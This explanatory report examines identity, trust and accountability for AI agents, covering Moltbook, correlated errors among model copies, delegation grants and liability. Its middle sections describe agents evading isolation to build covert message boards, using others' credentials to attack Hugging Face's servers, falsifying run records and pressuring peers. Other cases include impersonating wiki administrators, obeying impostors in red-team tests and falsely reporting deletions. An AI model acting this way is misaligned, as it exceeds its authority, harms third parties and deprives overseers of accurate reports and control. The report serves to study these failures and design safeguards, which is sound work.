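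Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours has a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 0.7 and a coefficient of about 0.18. With gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the mean is the same but the coefficient is 1.3. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of an agent running by itself and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts to measure, 27% were below 0.5, 37% were above 1 and the rest were in between.

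Li traced six viral topics to the accounts that started them. Three of these accounts had irregular timing, one was in the middle range, and two had posted too little to classify. None was clearly running by itself. Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", a stronger claim than three cases out of six can support. An agent can also post irregularly without human direction, because its server fails or because it only sometimes finds something to say.

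The site went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach, which provided a further test because every agent then needed a person to log it in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site came back, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were actively running those agents. But the outage also left a gap of nearly two days in the record of any agent that posted before and after it, which would make even a regular agent look irregular unless the calculation excluded the gap.

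Other evidence is consistent with Li's. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European working hours, although agents can run at any hour. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

For a time, a post under a known agent's name on Moltbook was no proof that the agent had written it. Wiz had found the site's database unsecured, and the news site 404 Media reported that anyone could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Bulletin avoids this failure because it stores only public keys, so a thief who copied its database couldn't sign anything. Signed posts would have protected Moltbook's agents from impersonation, but one person could still have run 88 agents, each with its own key.

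### How many witnesses ten copies make

Ten instances of one model can count for less than ten independent witnesses, even if they are honest, hold separate keys and work for different people. They would pass every check in Drake's registry if they ran on ten devices. Douceur worried about fake identities because a system gives several parties the same job so that one party's failure won't matter. That protection also disappears if separate parties fail in the same way.

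Anthropic found other identical choices besides the branch name that 18 of 30 agents shared. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a swarm had to "create something impressive", over half the agents built ray tracers (programs that draw realistic images) or compilers. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

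Suppose the developer asks instances of one model to review B's tax code, and each misses 20% of faults. If their errors were independent, three instances would all miss only 0.8% of faults. If they always made the same mistakes, they would still miss 20%. Now suppose that every instance misses the same 10% of faults, and that each also misses one in nine of the others at random. Each would still miss 20% in total, but three together would miss about 10%, and using ten or a thousand instances would barely lower that figure.

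Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent witnesses that *n* similar ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

ρ is the correlation between two witnesses' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. Averaging cancels out independent errors but not shared ones. Ten witnesses with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about five independent ones. In the blind-spot example, ρ is 0.44, so the ten reviewers are worth two.

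Even that overstates the value of the ten copies if the developer only needs one reviewer to notice each fault. About 10% of faults get past all ten copies, while 4% would get past two independent reviewers.

Anthropic's tests don't measure how often two instances make the same error, so nobody can use them to calculate how many independent witnesses a group of agreeing instances amounts to. If 18 of 30 agents choose one name, two agents picked at random have a 35% chance of both having chosen it. But a branch name can't be right or wrong, and agents may agree more on names than on faults in tax code. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all run on its models. Until somebody measures the correlation between errors for a given task, it seems safer to count ten near-identical instances that have read the same material as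 one or two witnesses.

This affects reputation scores even when nobody cheats. If ten instances of one model each give a tool a good rating, Cairn assigns the score a confidence of 10/13, or 77%. If those ratings carry only as much information as two independent ones, the confidence should be 2/5, or 40%. A rating service could give less weight to repeated ratings from the same model, but that requires knowing which model each rater uses. On Bulletin, agents report their own model, so an attacker could claim a different one for each account.

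The developer can learn more from a second reviewer by making it less like the first. She could use another company's model, although two models trained on similar text may miss some of the same faults. She could also give the reviewer the tax rules and the code without B's explanation, so that it can't adopt B's reasoning. For the rounding fault, running the program on old invoices that an accountant has checked would be better still, because that comparison doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

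## The message boards that OpenAI's agents built in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. They had no names, no mail and no shared task list. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages anyway. Over the next five days they invented names, mailboxes, task ownership and finally signatures.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which gave each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent had to use the flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag.

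Some of these tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

One agent with an impossible task posted the board's first message late on July 8: `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, the total was over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly because they hoped to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

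### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the analysis to other AI agents and checked what they could. OpenAI didn't pay the investigators but gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

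The analysis agents were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, which may have made those agents look better coordinated than they were. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that some of the analysis was deceptive. Nearly all the other attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators couldn't question.

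The evidence on teamwork is particularly incomplete. Wijk and colleagues had agents search every transcript for team structures and large joint projects, but the researchers didn't have time to read much of what the agents found. The episodes they describe are good evidence that these behaviours occurred, but weak evidence of how common they were.

OpenAI also chose the dates under investigation, could remove confidential material, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts. Some agents falsified parts of the records of their own runs, although the known cases were small, obvious tests. The investigators could still usually tell who wrote each message. In a random sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that sent them.

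### Names, addresses and mailboxes

The agents named themselves, often after their tasks. PHASEONE10841, which started the board, named itself after its target program and task number. Such a name doesn't distinguish agents with the same task, which called each other "exact duplicates" and sometimes formed teams. They could add a letter, so 23619B, 23619E and 23619F were probably three agents on task 23619. OpenAI's agents could choose different names more easily because they had different task numbers to build on, unlike the agents in Anthropic's experiment that picked the same branch name.

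Each message was a single line of words joined by underscores, often including the message type, sender, recipient, time and an address for replies. For instance, when V8REG asked V8BIGINT392B about its research, it ended the message with `REPLY_zzANSWER_V8REG` to tell the recipient how to label its answer so that V8REG could find it. By a strict count, 24,778 messages used this kind of addressing. The agents filled in the sender's name themselves, so anyone could have faked it.

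Mailboxes came a day later, because the board had become too big to read. On the evening of July 9, one agent noticed that the list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes, or several million tokens. It created a mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it.

About five hours later, 23619E had the same idea, apparently independently. It then tried to write to 23619B's inbox, which didn't exist because B hadn't heard of the new convention. B's first letter to E's inbox arrived five hours after that. Other agents copied the pattern when they came across a working mailbox, and one of their mailboxes eventually held 124 items. Each new mailbox was useful only if other agents knew to write to it, which depended on how far the convention had spread.

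### A successor with a larger budget

Each agent had a budget that limited how long it could run. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 posted that it had much more budget left. It asked for the older agent's notes and promised `WILL_CREDIT_AND_COLLAB`. It called itself PHASEONE followed by a word that OpenAI redacted, and said in its reasoning that it chose the name to distinguish itself from PHASEONE10841.

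The promise of credit probably meant little, since the investigators describe no record of credit on the board and no way for credit to improve an agent's score. PHASEONE10841 doesn't seem to have needed an incentive. It reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and sent a compressed file of its findings. The newcomer thanked PHASEONE10841 and skipped at least one check that the notes listed as done.

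This is the case of the successor that inherits B's notes and job. PHASEONE10841 was still running, so having separate names let other agents write to either one, and the shared first word showed that the two were connected. The names were harder for people to follow, and the investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it usually meant the successor.

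The successor became one of the board's main coordinators. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments. In one, it told another agent which parts of a job to take, listed the parts it would do itself, and asked the agent to avoid duplicating work. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators had become more active.

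Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about a sixth to a half.

Nobody had appointed the successor. In Anthropic's game experiment, naming one agent CEO made little difference, but this comparison can't show that a leader who emerges from the group does better. The experiment measured how well the agents combined their work, whereas the figures from the board show only who received assignments. Wijk and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. In one case, the successor put an agent in charge of studying why the agents' computing environments kept resetting, and that agent made little progress.

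### HOLD, VETO and owner

The agents developed a small vocabulary for managing things they shared. They used HOLD to ask others to wait or leave something alone, VETO to object to a proposal, and STOP to tell agents to stop. The "owner" was the agent responsible for a file or a piece of work.

These rules could work well. In one team, whose members called each other by single letters, only B was supposed to write to one shared file. The file disappeared and B didn't answer. D had a copy but wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up how C had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when no one vetoed this. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over.

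B's claim expired like a lease when B stopped responding, but D had to decide for itself how long to wait. Another agent announced a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. That wait was too short for silence to be good evidence of agreement, because an agent in the middle of a tool call could easily have missed the message.

No software enforced a HOLD. One agent noted that many others were violating a HOLD but decided to obey it anyway. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, and suspected recklessness or malice. Some of Cursor's agents likewise changed a shared file without taking the lock.

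Some agents also treated these rules as permission to act. One asked the board to approve or veto its plan to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected appears to be 38148c, which had given the board other people's Hugging Face credentials.

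In another case, an agent found that it had access to a cloud service. It saw no HOLD or rule on the board against using the credentials, so it concluded that it was free to explore. But no agent on the board had the authority to give that permission.

### Agents recruited for risky experiments

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way. They described an agent as "poisoned" once it had seen its calculated flag.

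To learn more about the scoring, the successor wanted experiments that could ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. It assigned long-running agents as recruiters, and they looked for agents with little budget left because those agents had little to lose. The last-period problem would suggest that such agents are the least likely to help.

The agents could be insistent with each other. KAM1196A agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. ARVO36861B told it that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should "honor commit". KAM1196A's gut feeling was against it, but it reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go". The investigators aren't certain that it went through with the experiment. Another agent, which had a very large budget left, gave in after others told it to `SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW`.

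Some volunteers suffered the consequences of risky tests. Agent 53927 agreed to try an action that might crash its run and promised to report the result, but it never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents were posting warnings not to repeat the test, and agent 53927's transcript ends there. By contrast, agent 49903 proposed a type of experiment that several others tried, but when its own turn came, it judged the risk too high and removed its version minutes before submitting.

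The recruiters' argument was also wrong. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scoring didn't check transcripts, so poisoned agents could have got full marks by submitting the flag they already had. Those that ruined their runs instead gave up a dishonest pass.

### Signatures on the last day

For more than four days, the board had no way to authenticate messages. At about 07:00 UTC on July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as someone else and triggered an unwanted action. Another agent reasoned that "names can be posted by anyone".

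An agent called CDA23 then posted an Ed25519 public key and a rule that future GO messages would need a signature. Agents added the signature to the end of each message. In just over two hours, 19 agents posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. CDA23 sent 90 of these, and three agents signed only once.

At least one agent checked several of the signatures and posted that they were valid. Another planned to sign only important approvals and acknowledgements. One agent saw a message that looked signed and considered checking the signature, but ran the script without doing so. It then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation.

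Because there was no trusted list of keys, even a careful signature check would have shown only that a message came from whoever had posted that key under that name. It couldn't show that the same agent had used the name the day before. Agents could also have replayed an old signed GO unless its text ruled that out.

Most of the board's activity was over by then, but agents that found it after July 13 adopted signing from its messages and signed much more. Wijk and colleagues didn't study that period.

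### The German wiki

In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described an earlier and simpler case. It reported about 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that had otherwise received only 20 edits in ten years. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the web.

The agents had to look up answers to a series of questions, usually five. They had plenty of time for the first, but sometimes only about a minute for each of the others. Many got questions that other agents had already answered, so a stored answer could save them the search. They began by posting useful links on May 24 and started writing to each other in large numbers on June 16. They made about 13,000 edits over the next week, then nearly stopped editing a day after people who appeared to be OpenAI employees started visiting the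 site.

The agents gave themselves more than 3,700 names, such as OpenAIJul3Watcher and OAIResearchMar26. These combined words from the task with a date, because each agent had apparently received a different, random date. Some names on the July board, such as APR05 and DEC30C159, also seem to contain dates and may have the same origin.

The wiki has about five posts per name, while the July board had more than 50 messages per agent, not counting files. But the researchers who studied the wiki could see only the agents' posts, not their reasoning or transcripts, so they couldn't tell whether an agent kept one name. The 3,700 names may belong to far fewer agents. The wiki is therefore weaker evidence than the July board that agents maintain lasting identities by themselves.

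The agents also had to deal with the wiki's human moderators. The agents noticed that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. One agent posted a notice telling readers which page to try if the current one disappeared, according to Willison. Some agents tried to impersonate administrators.

An agent with "OpenAI" in its name wasn't necessarily run by OpenAI, so the researchers relied more on network addresses. Of about 17,000 edits, 98.5% came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses, and ChatGPT's tool for fetching web pages usually read the same pages within minutes. OpenAI has since acknowledged the activity. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the activity wasn't related to Hugging Face, and the researchers also think a different group of agents was responsible.

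Other such boards may exist. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds are just a few posts, and many lack independent confirmation.

### What worked without signatures

On the July board, names, reply addresses, mailboxes and the handover of notes worked well enough for hundreds of agents to divide up work. This was partly because few agents had anything to gain from lying. They mostly had the same goal, and the investigators noticed no agents using the others' work without contributing.

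The agents could also test many of the claims they read. When c03220 suggested how OpenAI generated the flags, V8SAME extracted the real flag from its own target and confirmed that the method produced it, so c03220's message didn't need a signature. Agents also soon pointed out the mistake when an agent wrongly predicted the next wave of resets.

The agents couldn't easily test their belief about the scoring program, because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer. PHASEONE10841 passed the belief to its successor as an established fact, and large projects then depended on it. Hundreds of agents agreed, but they had drawn on the same research paper and one another's messages, so their agreement was far weaker evidence than if they had reached the belief independently.

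Signatures were more useful for commands than for factual claims. An agent can check a claim about a flag by running a program, but it can't check "HOLD" or "GO" that way, because what matters is who sent the command. CDA23 put signatures on commands, where the board most needed them. The wiki's agents needed signatures less, since most of their posts were answers, links and data.

### Whether shared weights explain the trust

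The first message would mean very little to most human readers, but other agents often understood such messages at once. This may be because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same research model. Wijk and colleagues suggest that being copies of the same or similar models, with similar tasks, gave the agents a shared context.

Shared weights do not explain the agents' trust in each other very well. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so participants didn't need to have the same weights. In Anthropic's migration experiment, instances of one model with conflicting tasks quickly turned on each other. On OpenAI's board, nothing suggests that one agent's success reduced another's score, so agents usually lost little by helping.

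Training probably mattered too. OpenAI teaches its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. It later found that agents had sometimes improvised their own channels during training, and that training had reinforced this. On May 12, for example, one left a note asking any agent that found a certain file to upload it. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

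The agents may therefore have learned that messages from other agents are usually worth reading and answering. Copies of a model share the habits its training produced, so this explanation partly overlaps with the one based on shared weights. An experiment could separate the two by adding agents from another company to a board, or by giving copies of one model conflicting goals. Nobody has reported such a test on a board like this one.

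### How far coordination served the attack

The agents were willing to break rules before the July board existed. In May, an agent that couldn't find a file used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for it. The board let hundreds of agents act on one agent's discovery. On July 11, agent 38148c found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face. Another agent reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds abandoned other projects to join in. Coordinators then divided them into "lanes".

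The attack involved over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. By that afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files were about the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

An analysis agent examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. By this count, most weren't simply following orders, but the investigators didn't check the classifications carefully.

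Agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". This agent joined in partly because it had seen other agents' misconduct on the board. Another agent saw the activity as malicious and stayed out.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one. Some raised concerns on the board instead, where most readers were taking part in the attack.

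Early on July 12, many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time, which greatly weakened the attack. The investigators don't know why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. By then, the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scoring program.

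## Who answers for an agent's conduct

After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could trace almost every message they sampled to the agent that had sent it. But Hugging Face could hold only OpenAI responsible, because the agents had no money and many had already stopped running.

The developer of the billing program has a smaller version of this problem. A signed commit shows her that agent B introduced the fault that charged customers tax twice, but knowing this neither refunds the customers nor prevents a repeat. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) suggests that liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents. If an agent overspends on a trip, somebody has to work out which parties were involved and what authority each had before deciding who pays.

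### Penalties and whom they reach

A lower reputation score hurts the developer's business because her agent loses clients. The new score may not reach B unless the harness adds it to B's context, as with the sellers that Yang and colleagues simulated. A lower score doesn't compensate the customers who overpaid.

Revoking B's key stops B wherever others check the key, but the developer can give the same model and notes a new key within minutes. People also forget to revoke keys. In Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, John Fiske of the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, warns of identities that remain after their agents are gone and of unused credentials that attackers could exploit.

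When a deposit is forfeited, whoever put up the money loses it, and that is normally the principal. The money can go to the overcharged customers, but it can repay them only up to the amount deposited.

Shutting B down ends one instance, but any copies keep running, and a successor that loads B's notes may inherit the mistake. Whether the threat of shutdown could influence B beforehand depends partly on what B's model treats as itself, which training can change.

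Retraining can change the model's tendencies in every copy that gets the new weights. It is slow, and usually only the company that made the model can do it. It also alters agents whose principals had nothing to do with the fault. It can even reinforce bad behaviour, as OpenAI's training did with unauthorised communication between its agents. The developer's nearest substitute is to change B's instructions or add a lesson to its notes, which may help as long as B reads them and nobody deletes them.

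Liability for the principal reaches someone who has money and can change how the agent works. Suppose an extra review of tax changes costs the developer $50 a month. It cuts the monthly chance of a fault that costs customers $10,000 from 2% to 1%, so it prevents an expected $100 of harm. But the developer pays for that harm only if the customers can trace the fault to her and win their claim. If *t* is the chance of this, the review saves her money when

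t × (0.02 − 0.01) × $10,000 > $50

or when *t* is above one half. Tying B to its principal raises *t*, which is how identification can improve conduct even if B is indifferent to penalties. This fails if the developer can't pay. With only $3,000 to lose, she would save at most $30 a month by doing the review, even if customers always traced the fault to her. Compulsory insurance or a larger deposit could help in that case.

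Arbel and colleagues argue that even a careful principal may be unable to foresee what an agent does. For such faults, the company behind the model or the harness may be a better party to hold responsible. *Agents of Chaos* cites legal scholars who would hold these companies liable for defective design, or make them give up profits gained unjustly at others' expense.

Businesses are already making their own rules. According to Biometric Update's *Indicio*, Delta lets agents book flights through customers' accounts but holds the customers responsible for overseeing the agents, while United announced in November 2026 that it would block unauthorised agents. Plenty of law covers delegation, but Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* notes that lawmakers wrote it for human representatives such as estate agents.

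### A delegation chain, link by link

Suppose the developer authorises A to work on the billing repository for one day, and A wants B's help with the tax file. They can record this in two signed grants:

1. On Monday at 09:00, the developer signs a grant that lets the holder of A's key change the repository until 09:00 on Tuesday and pass on part of this permission once.
2. At 13:00, A's harness signs a second grant, which lets the holder of B's key change the tax file until 17:00 and forbids further delegation. It includes the hash of the first grant.
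3. At 14:00, B's harness signs a request to change the tax file and sends it to the repository with both grants.

The repository already trusts the developer's public key. It checks that she signed the first grant, that the key named in the first grant signed the second, and that the key named in the second signed the request. It also checks that both grants are still in force, that A had the right to delegate, and that the request falls within both grants.

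B can do only what both grants allow:

B's permission = developer's grant ∩ A's grant

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between the two. If A tried to give B the whole repository until Friday, B would still lose access on Tuesday at 09:00, because A's own permission ends then. A stricter repository could reject the second grant altogether.

*Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, recommends that each step in a delegation only narrow the authority it passes on. Outsiders often can't check this from today's access tokens, which contain a fixed list of permissions. Frequently, only the issuer's internal policy stops a later step from exceeding the authority of an earlier one. If an agent wanted to use its permission at another company, that company might have to trust the issuer that no step had exceeded its authority.

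Governments face the same gap. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated existing public systems on the checks a government service must make before letting an agent act. She rated them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing whom the agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. She said a way to confirm that a particular action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built".

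### Cancelling a permission

If the developer cancels her grant to A at 15:00, B's permission should end too, because every check of B's requests starts with that grant. If A cancels only its grant to B, B has to stop but A can carry on.

The repository needs a way to detect that B's grant has been cancelled. It could check with the developer's server before accepting each request, but then all work stops whenever that server fails. It could keep a copy of a list of cancelled grants, but if it updates the copy once an hour, B can continue for up to an hour after the cancellation. A third option is to issue grants that expire so quickly that cancelling them hardly matters. With ten-minute grants, a thief who steals B's key can use it for at most ten minutes once renewals stop, but 24 hours of work takes 144 grants.

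Cancelling B's grant may also leave in place any access B has already obtained with it. If B got a password for a test server at 14:30 and the server never checks the grants again, the password still works after 15:00. In May 2026, Kieran Sweeney, an engineer, raised a related problem on an internet standards mailing list, asking for guidance on chains in which one step relies on a cookie or an API key, a fixed string that grants access to a service. Anyone who has such a string can usually use it, so the next service may receive no record of who delegated what.

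### When B exceeds its task

If B tries to change the orders file, the repository rejects the change and logs whose key signed the request. Responsibility is harder to assign when B stays within its permission but goes beyond its task. Suppose B was meant to correct the tax on new sales, but it also rewrites how the same file handles refunds, and customers lose money. The grants are valid whether B ignored A's instructions, A told it to simplify the whole function, the developer's original request was ambiguous, or B obeyed a comment that a stranger planted in the code.

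*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records of all three steps, the user can't tell which company to ask for a refund.

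The design has four kinds of record: conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission. A shared identifier links the records across companies. Each party records its own part, and a service records the request it received, not the agent's account of it. An auditing service separate from the agent then signs the records and submits them to a log that nobody can alter without detection.

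An auditor could investigate the refund fault by comparing the developer's instruction, A's letter to B and B's commit. If the letter limited B to new sales, B exceeded its task. If A made an ambiguous request, such as "clean up the rounding", a large part of the fault lies with A, and even a complete record can't resolve the ambiguity.

The customers don't need this answer to get their money back, since the developer is the principal of both agents. The answer matters more to them when A and B work for different companies, because each company can blame the other.

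Kühlewind and Birkholz say their design doesn't solve three problems: a hostile service that refuses to record what happened, collusion among all the operators, and a model with bad goals. The records are also meant for use after the event, so they wouldn't stop B from making the change.

### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

*Agents of Chaos* reports the results of a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to trick six agents. Each agent ran in OpenClaw on its own virtual machine, with email, Discord and a memory it could edit. It could run any command on that machine and rewrite its own instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

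The table summarises the eleven case studies. The last column is an assessment of whether the agent would have avoided the problem if it had reliably known who was writing to it.

| Case | What happened | Would a verified sender have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A secret | Ash disabled its email program to protect a stranger's secret, but the message survived on the mail server | Only with a rule about whom to obey |
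| 2. Requests from strangers | Agents ran commands for almost anyone, and Ash handed over 124 email records | Only with such a rule |
| 3. Private data | Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number, then passed on the email that contained it | Only with such a rule |
| 4. Loops | Ash and Flux answered each other for about an hour | No |
| 5. Overload | Ten large email attachments disabled a mail server | No |
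| 6. The provider's influence | Quinn's replies on politically sensitive subjects broke off with an "unknown error" | No |
| 7. Guilt | A researcher shamed Ash into deleting names from its memory and agreeing to leave the server | Only with such a rule |
| 8. Impersonation | Ash accepted a stranger as its principal and wiped its own files | Yes |
| 9. Shared skills | Doug taught Mira how to download research papers | No harm occurred |
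| 10. Planted rules | Ash followed a "constitution" that a stranger could edit, and removed people from the server | Only if Ash had also checked who edited it |
| 11. Libel | A researcher posing as Ash's principal got it to email a false accusation to its contacts | Yes |

Verified identities alone would have prevented two of the ten harmful cases. In several others, the agent knew it was dealing with a stranger and obeyed anyway, so what was missing was authorisation. The impersonation case shows how easily an agent can lose a good identity check between channels. Ash refused a false name in a shared channel because the account's permanent ID was different, but later accepted the same name in a private channel, where it had no record of the earlier refusal.

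Several agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. Ash claimed to have deleted the secret, but its principal could still see the message in the mailbox. In the guilt case, it announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then replied to the next person who wrote. An audit trail based on such statements would be wrong, which is a good reason for services to keep their own records.

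The agents resisted some attacks. They refused to forge an email's sender, and more than 14 versions of a fake command claiming special authority failed. In another test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira from an unfamiliar address, claimed to be their principal and said that a thief had taken over his accounts. Both agents rejected the email, but they checked their judgment by asking the Discord account that the thief had supposedly stolen. Each then took the other's agreement as further support.

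These results show that the failures can happen, but not how often they do. The researchers were trying to break the agents and ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people message the agents. The models are several months old, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

*Agents of Chaos* lists five parties who might be at fault in the first case: the stranger who made the request, the agent, the principal who set no access controls, the developers of the harness, and the company that trained the model. It does not decide among them. In practice, the principal reinstalled the email program himself.

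### The case for requiring identities

In most of these cases, everyone involved was a colleague in the same experiment, so it was easy to find out who was behind each message. But a stranger who loses money to an agent on the open internet may be unable to find out who is behind it. This is the main argument for requiring agents to have a persistent identity tied to a principal.

Chan, who led the earlier proposal for instance IDs, and several co-authors use the term "identity binding" in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) for authenticating a person or organisation and then linking that party to an agent or its actions. AI agents aren't legal entities, so this link gives a victim someone to pursue. The researchers think it could help even when that party isn't fully responsible for everything the agent did, perhaps because the party can at least stop the agent or explain its instructions.

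Google DeepMind's *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that agents are beginning to trade at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight, and discusses what such markets would need to remain safe and accountable. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, argues that very general capabilities could first appear in groups of more limited agents working together. Testing agents one at a time could miss this, so the paper proposes controlled markets with auditing and reputation systems. An auditor in such a market would need to know which agents share a principal, because 50 agents working for one company can do things that the same number of unrelated agents can't.

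Estonia plans to assign digital identities to AI agents, and China has announced a single framework for managing the identities of all AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*.

### Surveillance, exclusion and control

The strongest objection is about privacy. A browsing history shows which airline sites someone visited. Flanagan points out that an agent's requests could also show that the person has a medical condition, can't spend more than a certain amount, and is flying to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. If every request carries the same identifier, companies can combine what they know. Audit trails make this worse because, as Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge, the identifier linking the records could let services track an agent, and therefore its user, from one service to the next. Even a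 log that stores only hashes shows that an interaction took place and when.

Registration also costs small operators more per job. If an annual identity check costs $1,000, a company whose agents do a million jobs a year pays a tenth of a cent per job, while a hobbyist whose agent does a hundred pays $10. Registration may also harm users, such as the people Flanagan mentions who need an agent's help with websites because of a disability. If a site accepts only agents on an approved list and theirs isn't on it, they lose access to the site.

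Whoever runs that list gains considerable power. In an example from Indicio, an identity company, an airline checks a central list before it accepts a traveller's agent. The company that keeps the list sees every booking and can charge for each check, and if its system fails, the agent stops working. Indicio promotes an alternative, so it has an interest in this argument, but the problem is real. The companies that approve agents may also have a motive to keep some out. As Flanagan notes, an agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest product without seeing an advertisement threatens some existing businesses.

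Finally, the agents that do the most harm may never register. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* reports that Spain's data protection agency received its first notification of a personal data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. The agent found ways to log in, altered personal data and gained access to invoices. An attacker planning something similar is unlikely to register the agent under a real name. OpenAI's agents used other people's working credentials against Hugging Face, so a check for valid credentials alone would have let them through.

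### Pseudonyms that open on cause

A partial answer to the privacy objection is to bind an agent to its principal but keep the principal's name secret unless something goes wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* stresses that linking an identity to an agent doesn't mean publishing it. One way to do this would be:

1. An issuer checks the developer's documents and gives her a credential.
2. From this, she creates a separate pseudonym for each service her agents use. She attaches her encrypted name, with a mathematical proof that it matches the name the issuer checked.
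3. Three bodies, such as a court, a regulator and a civil-liberties group, each hold part of the decryption key. Any two of them can open a name together, but none can do it alone.
4. A service that suffers a loss presents its evidence. If the court finds good cause, two of the bodies reveal that one name.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest similar protections for audit records. Where nobody needs to connect the records, agents could use a different identifier with each service. They could encrypt other identifiers so that only a particular auditor can read them.

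This works only if the bodies holding the key refuse weak or political requests. Services could still recognise the developer by her payment card or delivery address. Separate pseudonyms also weaken reputation, because an agent's bad record in one market isn't visible in the next. No arrangement can let strangers look up an agent's full history without also letting them connect its activities.

Exclusion is easier to reduce. Flanagan argues that a service can often check whether an agent has authority without learning who gave it, and sometimes doesn't need to identify the agent at all. A site could let anonymous agents read its prices at a limited rate and require a bound identity only for large payments. This would spare most hobbyists the cost of registration, though not those who want to handle money.

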